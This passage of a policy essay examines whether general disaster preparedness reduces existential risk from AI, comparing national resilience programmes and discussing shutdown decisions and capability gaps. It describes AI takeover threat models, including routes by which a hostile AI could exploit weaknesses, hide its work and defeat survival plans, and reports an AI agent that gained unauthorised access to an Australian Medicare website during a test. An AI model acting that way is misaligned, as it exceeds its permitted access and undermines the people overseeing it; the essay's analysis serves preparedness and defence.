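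Baum recommends looking for "co-benefits" (benefits unrelated to global catastrophe) and for ways to add protective measures to work people are already doing. For example, a health service that can handle ordinary outbreaks is also useful in a severe pandemic, so its supporters don't have to agree on how bad a pandemic could be. Food stocks and refuges help in smaller disasters too. Measures against unknown dangers are usually generic, so people worried about known dangers can support them as well. Baum concludes that people could probably reduce a large majority of the total risk without appealing to concern for the far future, although he offers a survey of measures and not a numerical estimate.

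The argument from co-benefits applies better to general preparedness than to most work on existential risk, but the everyday purpose determines how much people buy. The risk of winter storms can justify storing a week's fuel, and the risk of a bad harvest can justify storing several months' grain, but a nuclear winter could reduce harvests for years. Co-benefits are therefore likely to attract funding for the smaller version of a measure but not for the extra capacity needed in the worst cases.

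Baum recognises this limit and lists measures that people might justify only by appealing to the far future. One is a refuge that could operate without contact with the Earth's surface. Another is a permanent blockade of island nations to keep pandemics out. He would start with the cheap measures and turn to these only if the remaining risk required it.

### How risk registers leave out extreme risks

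Governments with money for preparedness also have to decide what to prepare for. In Britain, officials rank serious dangers in the classified National Security Risk Assessment and publish a version of it as the National Risk Register. A government department takes responsibility for each risk and writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which officials then score for likelihood and impact.

The official method, set out in a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), requires the scenario to be a "challenging yet plausible" version of the risk. This rule prevents one department from submitting its best case while another submits its worst. But the rule also excludes "highly unlikely extremes" (UK Government, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, 2026), which include the outcomes that matter most for existential risk.

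The assessment has a short time horizon too. Officials now estimate the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of other risks over five. In Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), a minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, agreed that the main focus was on the next five years. Mengesha and colleagues, relying on sources from 2018 and 2021, describe a stricter rule that excludes emerging risks if they are more than two years ahead or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year.

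A floor of 1 in 100,000 would exclude the largest asteroid impacts, but it doesn't explain why the register omits an AI catastrophe. If we spread Ord's 10% evenly over a century, the risk is about 1 in 950 a year, roughly 100 times the floor. Over five years it is about 0.5%, which falls in the register's second-lowest likelihood band (0.2% to 1%). The register's five-year horizon is a better explanation. A danger that officials expect in eight years falls outside the assessment, and by the time it falls within five years, there may be too little time to prepare.

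The scoring system also hides differences between extreme risks. Every risk below 0.2% falls in the lowest likelihood band, and the highest impact score is 5. A disaster that killed tens of thousands of people could get the same score as one that killed most of the population.

The register covers "acute" risks, meaning distinct events that need an emergency response. Officials classify AI as a "chronic" risk, one that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. They analyse it separately in the Cabinet Office's *Chronic Risks Analysis*. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister responsible pointed out in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis 2026), that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk.

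The 2026 register, published that July, contains 95 risks and scenarios. The new entries include a failure of digital systems, a cyberattack on data infrastructure and interference in elections. Officials also have to show how chronic risks could worsen acute ones, for example how AI could make cyberattacks faster. But the guide still classifies AI as chronic, which suits a gradual loss of human influence better than a system that escapes control over a weekend. Without an acute AI scenario, no department has to work out how many data centres it might need to shut down or how quickly.

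General capacity could still help in an unlisted catastrophe. According to the guide, the government prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services, and keeps national stockpiles and expert teams for any emergency. But the scenarios influence how much capacity it considers enough. In the worst-case river flood scenario, for example, the flood lasts two weeks and cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Supplies for that flood would be useful in a global catastrophe, but they could run out years before it ended.

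COVID-19 showed that a scenario can badly mislead planners. In UK Parliament's *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*, Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired a House of Lords committee on risk planning, recalled that advisers had told the government to expect up to 100 deaths from a coronavirus pandemic. More than 140,000 people in Britain had died by the time he spoke. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton told the committee that the government's risk assessment captured very uncertain or very unlikely risks poorly, so the country was probably unprepared for them.

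A UK parliamentary committee's 2021 report, *Preparing for extreme risks*, recommended building general resilience to unpredictable threats instead of trying to forecast and reduce each one. *Extreme Risks Working Paper 2021-1* (2021) proposed a Chief Risk Officer responsible for extreme risks across government, and an independent institute to check the officer's work. A basic version would have cost £8.26 million, about half of it an annual cost. That is a tiny sum for a government, so money alone can't explain why such reforms are slow.

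### What Britain has built since COVID-19

In July 2025 the British government published a Resilience Action Plan with an all-hazards approach. It aims to assess how resilient the country is, help the rest of society prepare, and strengthen the public sector's emergency system. Its large investments included £4.2 billion for flood defences and more than £1 billion for biosecurity facilities, both mostly hazard-specific. By comparison, a new fund to help charities and community groups in England take part in emergency work will receive up to £2.5 million between October 2026 and March 2029.

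The first annual progress report, the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), describes a National Capabilities Assessment, in which officials compare 23 response capabilities with what the reasonable worst-case scenarios would require. In 2026 they set up the government's first dedicated team to "red-team" the assessment, which means looking for weaknesses as an opponent would. The Cabinet Office reports that departments are dealing with the "systemic findings", but the assessment is internal, so the public can't tell how many of the 23 capabilities were adequate.

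Because the register doesn't list AI as an acute risk, Mengesha and colleagues call this assessment the only current route in Britain to preparing for an acute AI crisis. It isn't a strong route yet, because the assessment measures capabilities against existing scenarios and nobody is responsible for working out which capabilities several departments would have to provide at once in an AI crisis.

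The UK government has acted on some of Baroness Hallett's recommendations from the Covid-19 Inquiry. In autumn 2025 it held Exercise PEGASUS, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, over three main days. It used early findings from the exercise in its new pandemic strategy, published in March 2026, and plans to publish a full report in winter 2026. It has also given the Cabinet Office a stronger role in emergencies that affect the whole country, although departments still lead on most risks. Hallett also recommended an independent advisory body, but the Cabinet Office has instead tested a system of independent panels that it will convene itself.

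The government has also trained more than 4,500 civil servants in crisis management since 2023 and assessed local capabilities for handling problems ranging from evacuations to fuel shortages. In January 2026 it sent emergency alerts to about 500,000 people in Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly during a storm. These general capacities are useful, but the emergencies of the past year were far smaller than a global catastrophe.

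Progress has been slow even with a recent pandemic as motivation. COVID-19 reached Britain in early 2020, and the government published its action plan five years later. It won't change its risk assessment method until 2027, when it may start to consider several scenarios for each risk. The pandemic strategy runs until 2030. The alert system had its first public trials in 2013 and launched nationally in 2023.

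### Finland, Sweden and the European Union

Finland has kept up a broader system for much longer. It fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944 and has a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia. The law requires developers to include shelters in large new buildings, and the country now has about 50,000 shelters with room for some 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. A levy on energy helps pay for emergency supplies, so their funding depends less on annual budget negotiations. These supplies include enough grain for at least six months. Since 1961 the country has also run National Defence Courses, where politicians, officials, business leaders and journalists learn together how society would function in a crisis.

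The pandemic exposed faults in this system. Finland had preserved the institution and kept stockpiling, but it had not maintained every item in the stockpile. When it opened its stocks of protective equipment in March 2020, some of the masks were past their expiry dates. The National Emergency Supply Agency then bought masks that were unsuitable for hospitals, and its head resigned.

Preparedness can lapse when the perceived enemy disappears, as it did in Sweden. During the Cold War, Sweden had a "total defence" system that combined military and civilian preparations, including large stocks of food, fuel and medicine. It dismantled much of this in the 1990s and 2000s. The government ordered planning to resume in 2015, the year after Russia annexed Crimea, but Sweden had not rebuilt its medical stocks when COVID-19 arrived, and care homes and hospitals ran short of protective equipment. It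 sent every household a booklet on crisis and war in 2018 and an updated one in 2024. The legal duty to contribute to total defence, which covers residents aged 16 to 70, had stayed in force throughout, but it evidently wasn't enough to maintain the stocks.

The European Commission presented the European Union's Preparedness Union Strategy in March 2025, following a report by Sauli Niinistö, a former president of Finland. The strategy borrows much from the Nordic countries. Its 30 main actions include more stockpiling, regular exercises across the Union and advice to households to keep 72 hours of supplies. Those supplies would help after a storm and free emergency workers to look after others, but they would do little in a global food shortage. The Commission also depends on member states, which remain responsible for civil protection and can act at very different speeds.

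### The United States

The United States has passed a law specifically about global catastrophes, but the agency that would carry out much of the work has been unstable. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of December 2022 required an assessment of the risks within a year, but RAND didn't publish it until October 2024. The law also requires a strategy for meeting basic needs, an exercise to test that strategy, and a new assessment at least every ten years, which is a long interval for a subject that includes AI.

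FEMA, the federal emergency agency, is largely responsible for the strategy. After the attacks of September 2001, the government moved FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security and shifted attention and money towards counterterrorism. Hurricane Katrina exposed the agency's weakness in 2005. In 2006, Congress passed a law that restored many of FEMA's functions and required its head to have experience in emergency management.

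In 2025 President Trump proposed reducing or abolishing FEMA and giving states more responsibility. The administration dismissed FEMA's acting head in May, the day after he told Congress that eliminating the agency would not be in the public's interest. His replacement, also acting, had no background in managing natural disasters. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that FEMA's workforce shrank by almost a tenth between January and June.

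The administration also cancelled Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities, a grant programme that paid for protection before disasters. Twenty states went to court, and in December a federal judge ruled that the cancellation was unlawful. The law let the states challenge the cancellation, but it couldn't restore the lost months or guarantee that staff would return. A legal duty to prepare is weaker than it looks if a government can leave the responsible agency without experienced leaders.

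### What lasting programmes have in common

The table compares these programmes with Bangladesh's cyclone programme, which has lasted without a human enemy.

| Programme | Main motive | Time taken | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's comprehensive security | War with the Soviet Union, then fear of Russia | More than 80 years | COVID-19, with some faulty stocks |
| Sweden's total defence | The Cold War, then Russia again | Decades to build, and a rebuilding effort since 2015 | COVID-19, before it had rebuilt its stocks |
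| Bangladesh's cyclone programme | Frequent storms | Since 1972, with a major failure in 1991 | Many cyclones |
| Britain's resilience reforms | COVID-19, and increasingly Russia | Six years from the pandemic to the 2026 assessment | A national exercise |
| EU preparedness strategy | COVID-19 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Since 2025 | None of the whole strategy yet |
| US law on global catastrophes | Concern about several extreme risks | 22 months to produce an assessment | None |

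The programmes that have lasted protect against a danger people can picture, such as an invasion in Finland or a cyclone in Bangladesh. Britain is also planning for a possible war. Its new Home Defence Programme combines military and civilian planning, and officials are reviving the "War Books", the Cold War plans for how the government would prepare for war. Fear of Russia could lead governments to fund shelters, fuel and communications that would also help after a solar storm, but it gives them less reason to prepare for a catastrophe that harms every country and does not begin with an attack.

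Finland also places legal duties on builders and fuel companies in ordinary years, and has a source of funding that politicians don't have to defend annually. Its courses and exercises involve people outside government, who would notice if the system decayed. Bangladesh relies more on volunteers and on using its system often. These are only a few countries, chosen partly because their programmes survived, so we can't tell how much each feature contributed. Sweden's experience suggests that legal duties are not enough to sustain preparedness when there is no visible threat.

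Finland and Bangladesh took decades to build their systems, but they spent some of that time learning things that other countries can now copy. A government with a working crisis centre could add a radio network or a reserve of volunteers in a few years. Public trust and a shelter system that grows with the housing stock take longer to build. Britain's experience suggests that substantial reform takes five to ten years even after a disaster that killed many thousands of people, which is too slow if advanced AI becomes dangerous within the next few years.

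## How could general preparedness help in an AI catastrophe?

AI could lead to catastrophe in at least two ways. People could use it to cause a disaster of a familiar kind, such as a pandemic or a long power cut, or an AI system could itself act against people. General preparedness might reduce the danger by four routes:

1. Existing emergency capacity limits the damage when AI helps to cause a pandemic, a cyberattack or an infrastructure failure.
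2. Governments remove weaknesses that a hostile AI system could exploit, which makes a takeover harder.
3. Stocks and backups make it less harmful to shut down AI or digital services in an emergency, so leaders are more willing to order a shutdown.
4. Trained leaders and agencies make better decisions under pressure, and governments survive to manage the recovery.

### Adapting to AI that people already have

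All four routes assume that some dangerous AI systems will come into use despite efforts to prevent it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the same assumption. It traces harm through a series of steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to more users, one of them uses it harmfully, the use does some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI policy targets the first two steps by limiting what companies build or who can use it. Adaptation means reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has already spread.

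Bernardi and colleagues describe three kinds of adaptation. Avoidance makes harmful use of AI less likely, defence prevents that use from causing initial damage, and remedy limits the consequences of the damage. Suppose a criminal group uses AI to attack a city's waterworks. The threat of prison might deter the group (avoidance), up-to-date software might keep it out (defence), and a reserve of bottled water might keep people healthy if the attack succeeded (remedy). General preparedness is mostly remedy, with some defence.

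They argue that limiting access blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones, and that it will get harder as more developers learn to build advanced systems. Access is hardest to limit for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on how to govern such models, recommends preparing society for the misuse that safeguards fail to stop, as a supplement to governing AI.

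More than 100 contributors from 13 countries reached a similar view after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. The first edition of their research agenda, in 2025, covered risk assessment, safer development and control of AI systems after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) added societal resilience as a fourth area because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If so, restricting access to a leading model would give society at most about a year to prepare before something similar was freely available, which is much less time than Britain's reforms after COVID-19 have taken.

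Support from so many experts doesn't show that resilience measures work. The Singapore document lists research priorities, which are problems its contributors think nobody has solved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested", although it says some measures, such as plans for responding to cyberattacks, are relatively mature.

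Its examples are also narrower than the term "societal resilience" suggests. They include screening orders for synthetic DNA, responding to cyberattacks, teaching people to judge AI-generated media, and keeping a person involved in automated decisions. Each is meant for one kind of harm or a few related kinds, so someone could agree with everything in both documents and still see little reason for general preparations such as storing grain.

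### Familiar disasters with a new cause

General preparedness could help most simply when AI contributes to a kind of disaster that governments already prepare for. If someone used AI to help design a dangerous virus and released it, doctors would notice an unusual pattern of illness, laboratories would identify the virus, and health officials would trace contacts and isolate patients. Food reserves and trained volunteers would keep essential services going while staff were ill. Once the first patient is infectious, most of this work is the same whether or not AI helped to design the virus. Similarly, a hospital needs its generator in a blackout whether the cause is a storm or an AI-enabled attack on the grid.

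However, AI could make such disasters more frequent, faster or more severe. Bengio and colleagues report that new AI models have abruptly increased the number of real flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%, or more than elevenfold. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but someone still has to repair them. For example, a team that can repair 20 flaws a month could keep up with 15 reports a month, but if reports rose elevenfold to 165, its backlog would grow by 145 flaws every month.

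Official advice on AI-enabled cyberattacks is mostly older advice given with more urgency. In 2026 the Australian Government warned its departments that advanced AI would worsen the risks from known flaws, old systems and poor security habits, but it still considered basic cyber security its most effective defence. According to Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*, an annex to the warning explains that attackers can now exploit a flaw within hours instead of days. The annex recommends replacing or isolating old systems and preparing for incidents. Advice from several agencies, reported by Cyber Daily, includes testing response plans and training teams to contain an attack and recover from it.

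When an attack takes only hours, a plan that waits for a committee to meet the next morning may be too slow. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) recommends narrow, easily reversed automatic responses that officials have approved in advance. An exercise is a good time to agree on these responses, because participants can debate them without the pressure of a real attack.

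The ability to respond to a disaster is more valuable if AI makes that disaster more likely. In the earlier worked example, halving the chance that a global pandemic led to extinction reduced existential risk by 0.0003. If AI doubled the chance of a catastrophic pandemic, the same programme would reduce existential risk by 0.0006. That is still less than a third of the 0.002 reduction from a 5% cut in AI risk. The possibility that AI makes such disasters more likely is a good reason to spend more on public health and cyber security, but that spending would probably reduce existential risk only modestly, unless engineered pandemics are much more likely to cause extinction than the example assumes.

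### Raising the takeover threshold

General preparedness could also make it harder for an AI system to take control. A system trying to disempower humanity might exploit a weak health service by causing a pandemic, or blackmail an official into helping it. Removing these weaknesses would raise the takeover threshold, which is the level of ability a system needs to succeed. A system that could have taken over before might then fail, or have no good reason to try.

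Founders Pledge, which advises donors, suggests seven ways to raise the threshold, beginning with the shutdown mechanisms mentioned earlier. The others are:

- training important people to resist manipulation, bribery and blackmail
- agreeing in advance on how to contain a dangerous system
- closing gaps in defences against pandemics, nuclear war and other threats that a hostile system might exploit
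- keeping advanced AI out of critical areas such as the control of nuclear weapons
- giving even hostile systems a reason to cooperate, perhaps by guaranteeing them some resources
- improving general disaster preparedness

Only the last of these measures is general preparedness in the full sense. Training people to resist blackmail would also help against human spies, and pandemic defences are useful whoever causes the pandemic. The other measures are specific to AI.

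A simplified model shows what such measures could achieve. Suppose that, on an invented scale of AI ability from 0 to 100, a system could disempower humanity through a pandemic at 60, by disabling infrastructure at 65, or by manipulating leaders at 80. The takeover threshold is 60, the lowest of the three, because the system can choose the easiest method. Excellent biosecurity might raise the pandemic figure to 90, but the threshold would rise only to 65, because the system could attack infrastructure instead. If AI ability rose by ten points a year, AI would reach the new threshold six months later than the old one.

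An intelligent opponent, unlike an earthquake, would look for the weakest part of a city's defences, so moderate protection everywhere may be better than excellent protection in one place. But nobody knows how capable an AI would need to be to succeed by each method of attack. If manipulating leaders was easier all along, a government could spend billions on protecting power stations without raising the level of capability needed to cause a catastrophe. An AI system might also combine several methods.

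Raising the threshold mainly provides time, because a sufficiently capable system could still pass it. Six more months would be very valuable if researchers were close to finding a reliable way to control AI systems, but much less valuable if developers used the time only to build stronger ones.

Founders Pledge argues that resilience is probably easier to achieve than keeping unsafe AI out of use, because companies and states are racing to release more advanced systems, while governments already know a lot about managing crises. It has therefore granted $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to study how the US government could detect and respond to threats from advanced AI. But Founders Pledge raises money for this kind of work, and it doesn't estimate how much any of its seven suggestions would raise the threshold.

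### Making an emergency shutdown bearable

Suppose officials believe an AI system is operating outside anyone's control. They might be able to stop it by shutting down data centres or digital networks, but modern supply chains depend on those networks. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) warns that a disruption lasting only days could cause severe shortages. Losing electricity would be even more dangerous, because some people depend on it for life support. Leaders who expected a shutdown to kill many people might wait for stronger evidence, and by then it could be too late to stop the system.

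Gruetzemacher argues that preparedness could make leaders more willing to order a shutdown when one is necessary, because people would have enough food, medicine and backup power to live through it. Preparedness would then reduce existential risk without acting directly on the AI system.

The argument can be put as an inequality. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, s the chance that a shutdown would stop it, L the number of people the AI system would otherwise kill, and C the number the shutdown itself would kill. A shutdown saves lives on average if

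p × s × L > C, or p > C ÷ (s × L)

Suppose L is 50 million and s is 0.5. If a shutdown would kill 2 million people, leaders should order it only if they think there is more than an 8% chance that the danger is real. If preparation reduced the deaths from a shutdown to 200,000, this threshold would fall to 0.8%. Leaders could then justify acting on much weaker evidence, which usually means acting earlier.

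Ordinary stocks, such as grain reserves, can make a government less afraid of measures that might stop a hostile AI system, such as a shutdown. They matter more here than in the other routes specific to a hostile AI system. Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest place to begin, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He also mentions medicines, electricity and, in cold countries, winter supplies of natural gas. His argument applies only when someone has to authorise the shutdown, since an automatic one would go ahead however much leaders feared the consequences.

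Stocks would help little if the government had no way to carry out the shutdown. The chance of a timely shutdown is roughly the chance that the government is able to order an effective one, multiplied by the chance that it is then willing to. If those chances are 20% and 50%, the overall chance is 10%. Stocks that raised the chance of willingness to 80% would raise the overall chance to 16%, a gain of 6 percentage points. If the government instead had an 80% chance of being able, the same stocks would raise the overall chance from 40% to 64%, a gain of 24 points. General preparedness is therefore more useful to a country that has also done the AI-specific work of establishing legal powers and technical means.

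Gruetzemacher offers reasoning rather than data, and no government has faced this choice on a national scale. The inequality also leaves out political blame and credit, which leaders may care about. They would probably be blamed for deaths from a shutdown but get little credit for a catastrophe that never happened, much as Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief but not preparedness. Better stocks would reduce this problem by reducing the deaths, but a government might still hesitate.

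### Good decisions and a recovery that keeps governments intact

Even a government with ample supplies can respond badly. A warning has to reach someone with the authority to act, who then has to find the right specialists, weigh uncertain evidence and give an order that others will carry out. Governments can prepare for each step by naming a lead official, keeping lists of contacts, holding exercises and maintaining communications that don't rely on the affected systems. Mengesha and colleagues cite research by the London think tank Chatham House on the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19. In all three, officials didn't build the networks they needed until the crisis had begun.

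In an AI catastrophe, a government needs coordination as well as the means to act. Without coordination, a government that is able to shut down a system could still spend a week deciding which department should do it.

How a country recovers also matters. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery by whether governments continue to function and humanity can still change course, as well as by how quickly services return. He considers a recovery inadequate if it restores infrastructure but concentrates power. For example, a small group might take control during an AI emergency, restore electricity within a month and never give up its powers. If nobody could ever remove the group, this would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, even if almost everyone survived.

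Preparing for this kind of recovery costs little compared with stockpiling food. Parliaments and courts can plan how to meet when their buildings and networks are unusable. Officials can keep paper copies of electoral rolls, and legislators can write emergency laws that expire unless they vote to renew them. These measures would be just as useful after a war or a pandemic.

### The Australian Medicare case

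An incident in June 2026 tested some of these functions on a small scale. During an internal OpenAI test, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, was researching public spending on medicine. It gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and reached some non-public files. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister described the impact as relatively minor. The website was a legacy system of the kind that the government had told its departments to replace or isolate.

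The access took place on 18 June (19 June in Australia). OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, about 55 days later, but didn't tell the government for another 29 days, until 10 September. That was 84 days after the access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The warning reached the prime minister's office 9 days later, on 19 September, 93 days after the access.

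Documents the government released in November give an unusually detailed account of those last nine days. This table uses the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Ordinary crisis function | What happened |
|---|---|
| A channel for urgent warnings | OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips at 2.42am on a Thursday. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check |
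| Cover at weekends | Staff began to test whether the report was correct on Monday, although the agency has a security centre that works around the clock |
| Rules for escalation | Staff confirmed the problem on Tuesday and rated its impact as low. They told the national cyber agency that afternoon, but the minister's advisers heard only on Thursday, at a regular meeting |
| A list of people to inform | The AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator heard on Saturday, nine days after the email. That afternoon, the minister's office had asked whether anyone had contacted the institute |
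| Contacts at the company | Officials contacted OpenAI's Australian team after six days and arranged a call with its security team in San Francisco for 22 September |

None of these functions requires expertise in AI. A duty desk that took urgent reports day and night could have passed on the email within an hour. The security centre, which works around the clock, could have done the same. Emergency planners would say the agency had the equipment but lacked the capability, because nobody had arranged for the centre to receive messages from the public inbox.

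The "low" rating was reasonable if it measured the sensitivity of the data. But it didn't reflect the new feature of the incident, an AI agent entering a government system without anyone telling it to. Rating incidents by cause as well as damage might have brought in the AI Safety Institute days earlier.

The case also shows, on a very small scale, why leaders hesitate to shut systems down. Agency executives discussed the effects of taking the website offline before agreeing to it, and the site stayed up until 6pm on Tuesday, more than five days after the email. Deciding to disconnect a payment system or a power grid would be much harder than taking down a website used mainly by researchers looking for statistics.

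Most of the delay was OpenAI's responsibility, and better preparation by the government could have shortened only part of it. The company told ITPro that it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and to OpenAI's use of a public inbox. OpenAI had a better channel, because its chief executive had met the deputy prime minister about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. The company apologised for the incidents and its handling of them in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

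The delay seems to have done little further harm, since OpenAI found no sign that the agent still had access. The case is therefore weak evidence about a catastrophe, where an AI system might still be active while officials looked for the right phone number. But it is good evidence that a rich country with well-regarded cyber agencies hadn't made some very basic preparations.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that AI companies will have to disclose such incidents immediately. This is still a plan. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations are only for officials to consider reporting deadlines, and that they create no duty and set no starting date. The government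 also intends to clarify when its own agencies must report and escalate incidents. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the skilled people to carry out the plan would come from.

That question applies to other countries too. California's law on reporting serious AI incidents took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues argue that such laws assume a government can work out what caused an incident, contain it and repair the damage. In the Australian case, a strict deadline could have removed most of the 29 days that OpenAI took to report, but it would not have shortened the time before anyone read the inbox.

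### Which capabilities would an AI crisis require?

In a pilot study published in August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues examined this question more systematically, using the capability-based planning described earlier. They considered four classes of threat: AI-enabled biological threats, AI-enabled cyber threats, loss of control, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Their library contains 28 scenarios, and they listed 65 government capabilities, such as the ability to contain AI systems already in use.

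Rating every capability against every scenario would have taken 65 × 28 = 1,820 assessments for a single rater. The team had time for only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and rated each at most twice. Members of the team gave the ratings themselves, without a panel of outside experts. For each capability and scenario, they asked:

- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a generally competent government provide it in time without specific preparation?
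- Would the response fail without it?
- How much would it change the outcome?
- How much harm would using it do?

Coordination was the most widely useful capability. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule for setting priorities. The exception was a rule that counted a capability only if it could change the course of the crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use met it in 32%, the highest share of any capability.

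The team still recommends starting with coordination, because it costs little. Governments could name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and check which relationships they already have with AI developers, suppliers and foreign regulators. Both steps would have helped in the Medicare case.

All but one of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation in advance. The team measured the gap between the capabilities that scenarios called for and those that a competent government could improvise:

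| Class of threat | Gap that advance preparation would have to fill |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 62% |
| Concentration of power | 57% |
| Biological | 38% |
| Cyber | 36% |

Biological and cyber scenarios relied more on capacity that governments already have, such as health agencies and cyber response teams. This fits the first of the four routes, in which AI causes a familiar kind of disaster. Loss-of-control scenarios required much more new capacity, especially where the government would have to act on privately owned AI infrastructure.

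Loss-of-control scenarios also needed many capabilities at once. In some, the team judged 12 of the 13 indispensable, so lacking any one of them would make the response fail. If a government had an independent 90% chance of having each one ready, its chance of having all 12 would be 0.9¹², or about 28%. For a biological scenario that needed only three, it would be 0.9³, or about 73%. On this view, a government might get little benefit from its work until it had nearly finished, which would be a serious problem for a programme that depends on annual budgets.

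The yes-or-no ratings may exaggerate the problem. In a real crisis, a government that lacked one capability might make do with a poor substitute, or contain the system only in some places. But the team rated only a fifth of its list, so the total number of indispensable capabilities could be higher than 12.

Mengesha and colleagues call their assessments "arguably underpowered and limited" and treat the numbers as illustrations of the method. For actions that no state has taken, the ratings are informed guesses. The few raters all came from one team, so we don't know whether outside experts would agree. The ratings also assume a competent government, so the gaps could be larger in many countries. The team experimented with using AI models as raters, which would allow a much bigger study, but the models' ratings would first need to be checked against the judgement of human experts.

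In one scenario about concentrated power, which involves winning a race to build AI with human-level abilities, the team found that none of the capabilities on its list was indispensable. Either the list was missing something, or an emergency response was the wrong way to deal with the problem.

Seven of the 28 scenarios were existential. Nine of the 13 capabilities were also useful in less severe global catastrophes, so a government that prepared for those catastrophes would have much of what it needed in the worst cases. The other four were needed only in existential scenarios. These were the abilities to contain computing power, AI models, AI systems in use and the infrastructure that supports them, none of which can be replaced by food reserves or backup radios.

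## Which AI catastrophes would general preparedness not stop?

Stockpiles, radios and crisis centres could fail against AI in four ways. A hostile AI system might discover and defeat people's survival plans. It might act faster than anyone could respond. People might lose control of their future without any event that looked like an emergency. And the danger might arrive before governments had finished preparing. How serious each problem is depends on facts about future AI systems that nobody yet knows.

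### An opponent that can plan

Agency risk is the danger from an actor that deliberately tries to reach everyone and can anticipate how people plan to survive. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues arrive at this category by elimination. A catastrophe could kill everyone directly by being everywhere at once, like a toxin spread through the whole atmosphere, or by travelling with people, like a disease. Any other catastrophe would be extremely unlikely to reach every group by chance, so an actor would have to be trying to reach them. The category also includes a system that tries to reach everyone for some reason other than killing them, but kills them by accident.

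The argument against general preparedness has two premises:

1. Stocks, shelters and backup systems mostly work because the catastrophe doesn't react to them.
2. A hostile AI system far more capable than its opponents could learn about these preparations and adapt to them.

So preparations that work against a virus or a dark winter could fail against such a system. The second premise is plausible because preparations are hard to keep secret. Officials list warehouses in databases and publish their plans, and an evacuation route is useful only if thousands of people know it.

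An AI's agency also undermines Rodriguez's reason for expecting scattered survivors to carry on, which was that their fates are largely independent. In Rodriguez's example, 80 groups each had a 90% chance of dying out, so the chance of losing all of them was about 1 in 5,000. If there were a 30% chance that a hostile AI could search the whole planet, and it would then destroy any given group with a probability of 99.9%, the chance of extinction would be about 0.3 × 0.999^80, or 28%. Doubling the number of groups would lower this only to 26%, whereas in Rodriguez's example it would lower the chance to about 1 in 20 million.

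The best reply is that intelligence doesn't remove physical limits. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND Corporation scientist Michael Vermeer describes the results of a project he led to work out how AI could kill everyone. His team began with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out, then looked for scenarios involving nuclear weapons, disease or climate change that would prove it wrong.

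Nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors even if an AI system launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. The team couldn't rule out extinction from disease or industrial gases. A combination of diseases might come close to killing everyone, though the system would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make it uninhabitable.

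Vermeer concludes that an AI system would need four things to succeed:

- an objective that involved causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintained it had died

General preparedness could interfere with some of these. Officials who routinely investigate unexplained disruptions might notice a hidden project, and communities with stored food could stay isolated for longer.

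But the study is less reassuring about existential risk than about extinction. Vermeer's team chose to consider only outcomes in which everyone dies. A system that left millions of people alive but permanently powerless wouldn't have to hunt down survivors on every island. The team also examined only dangers that people already understand. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) compares this to a chimpanzee that feels safe from humans in a tree because it can't imagine ladders, chainsaws or helicopters.

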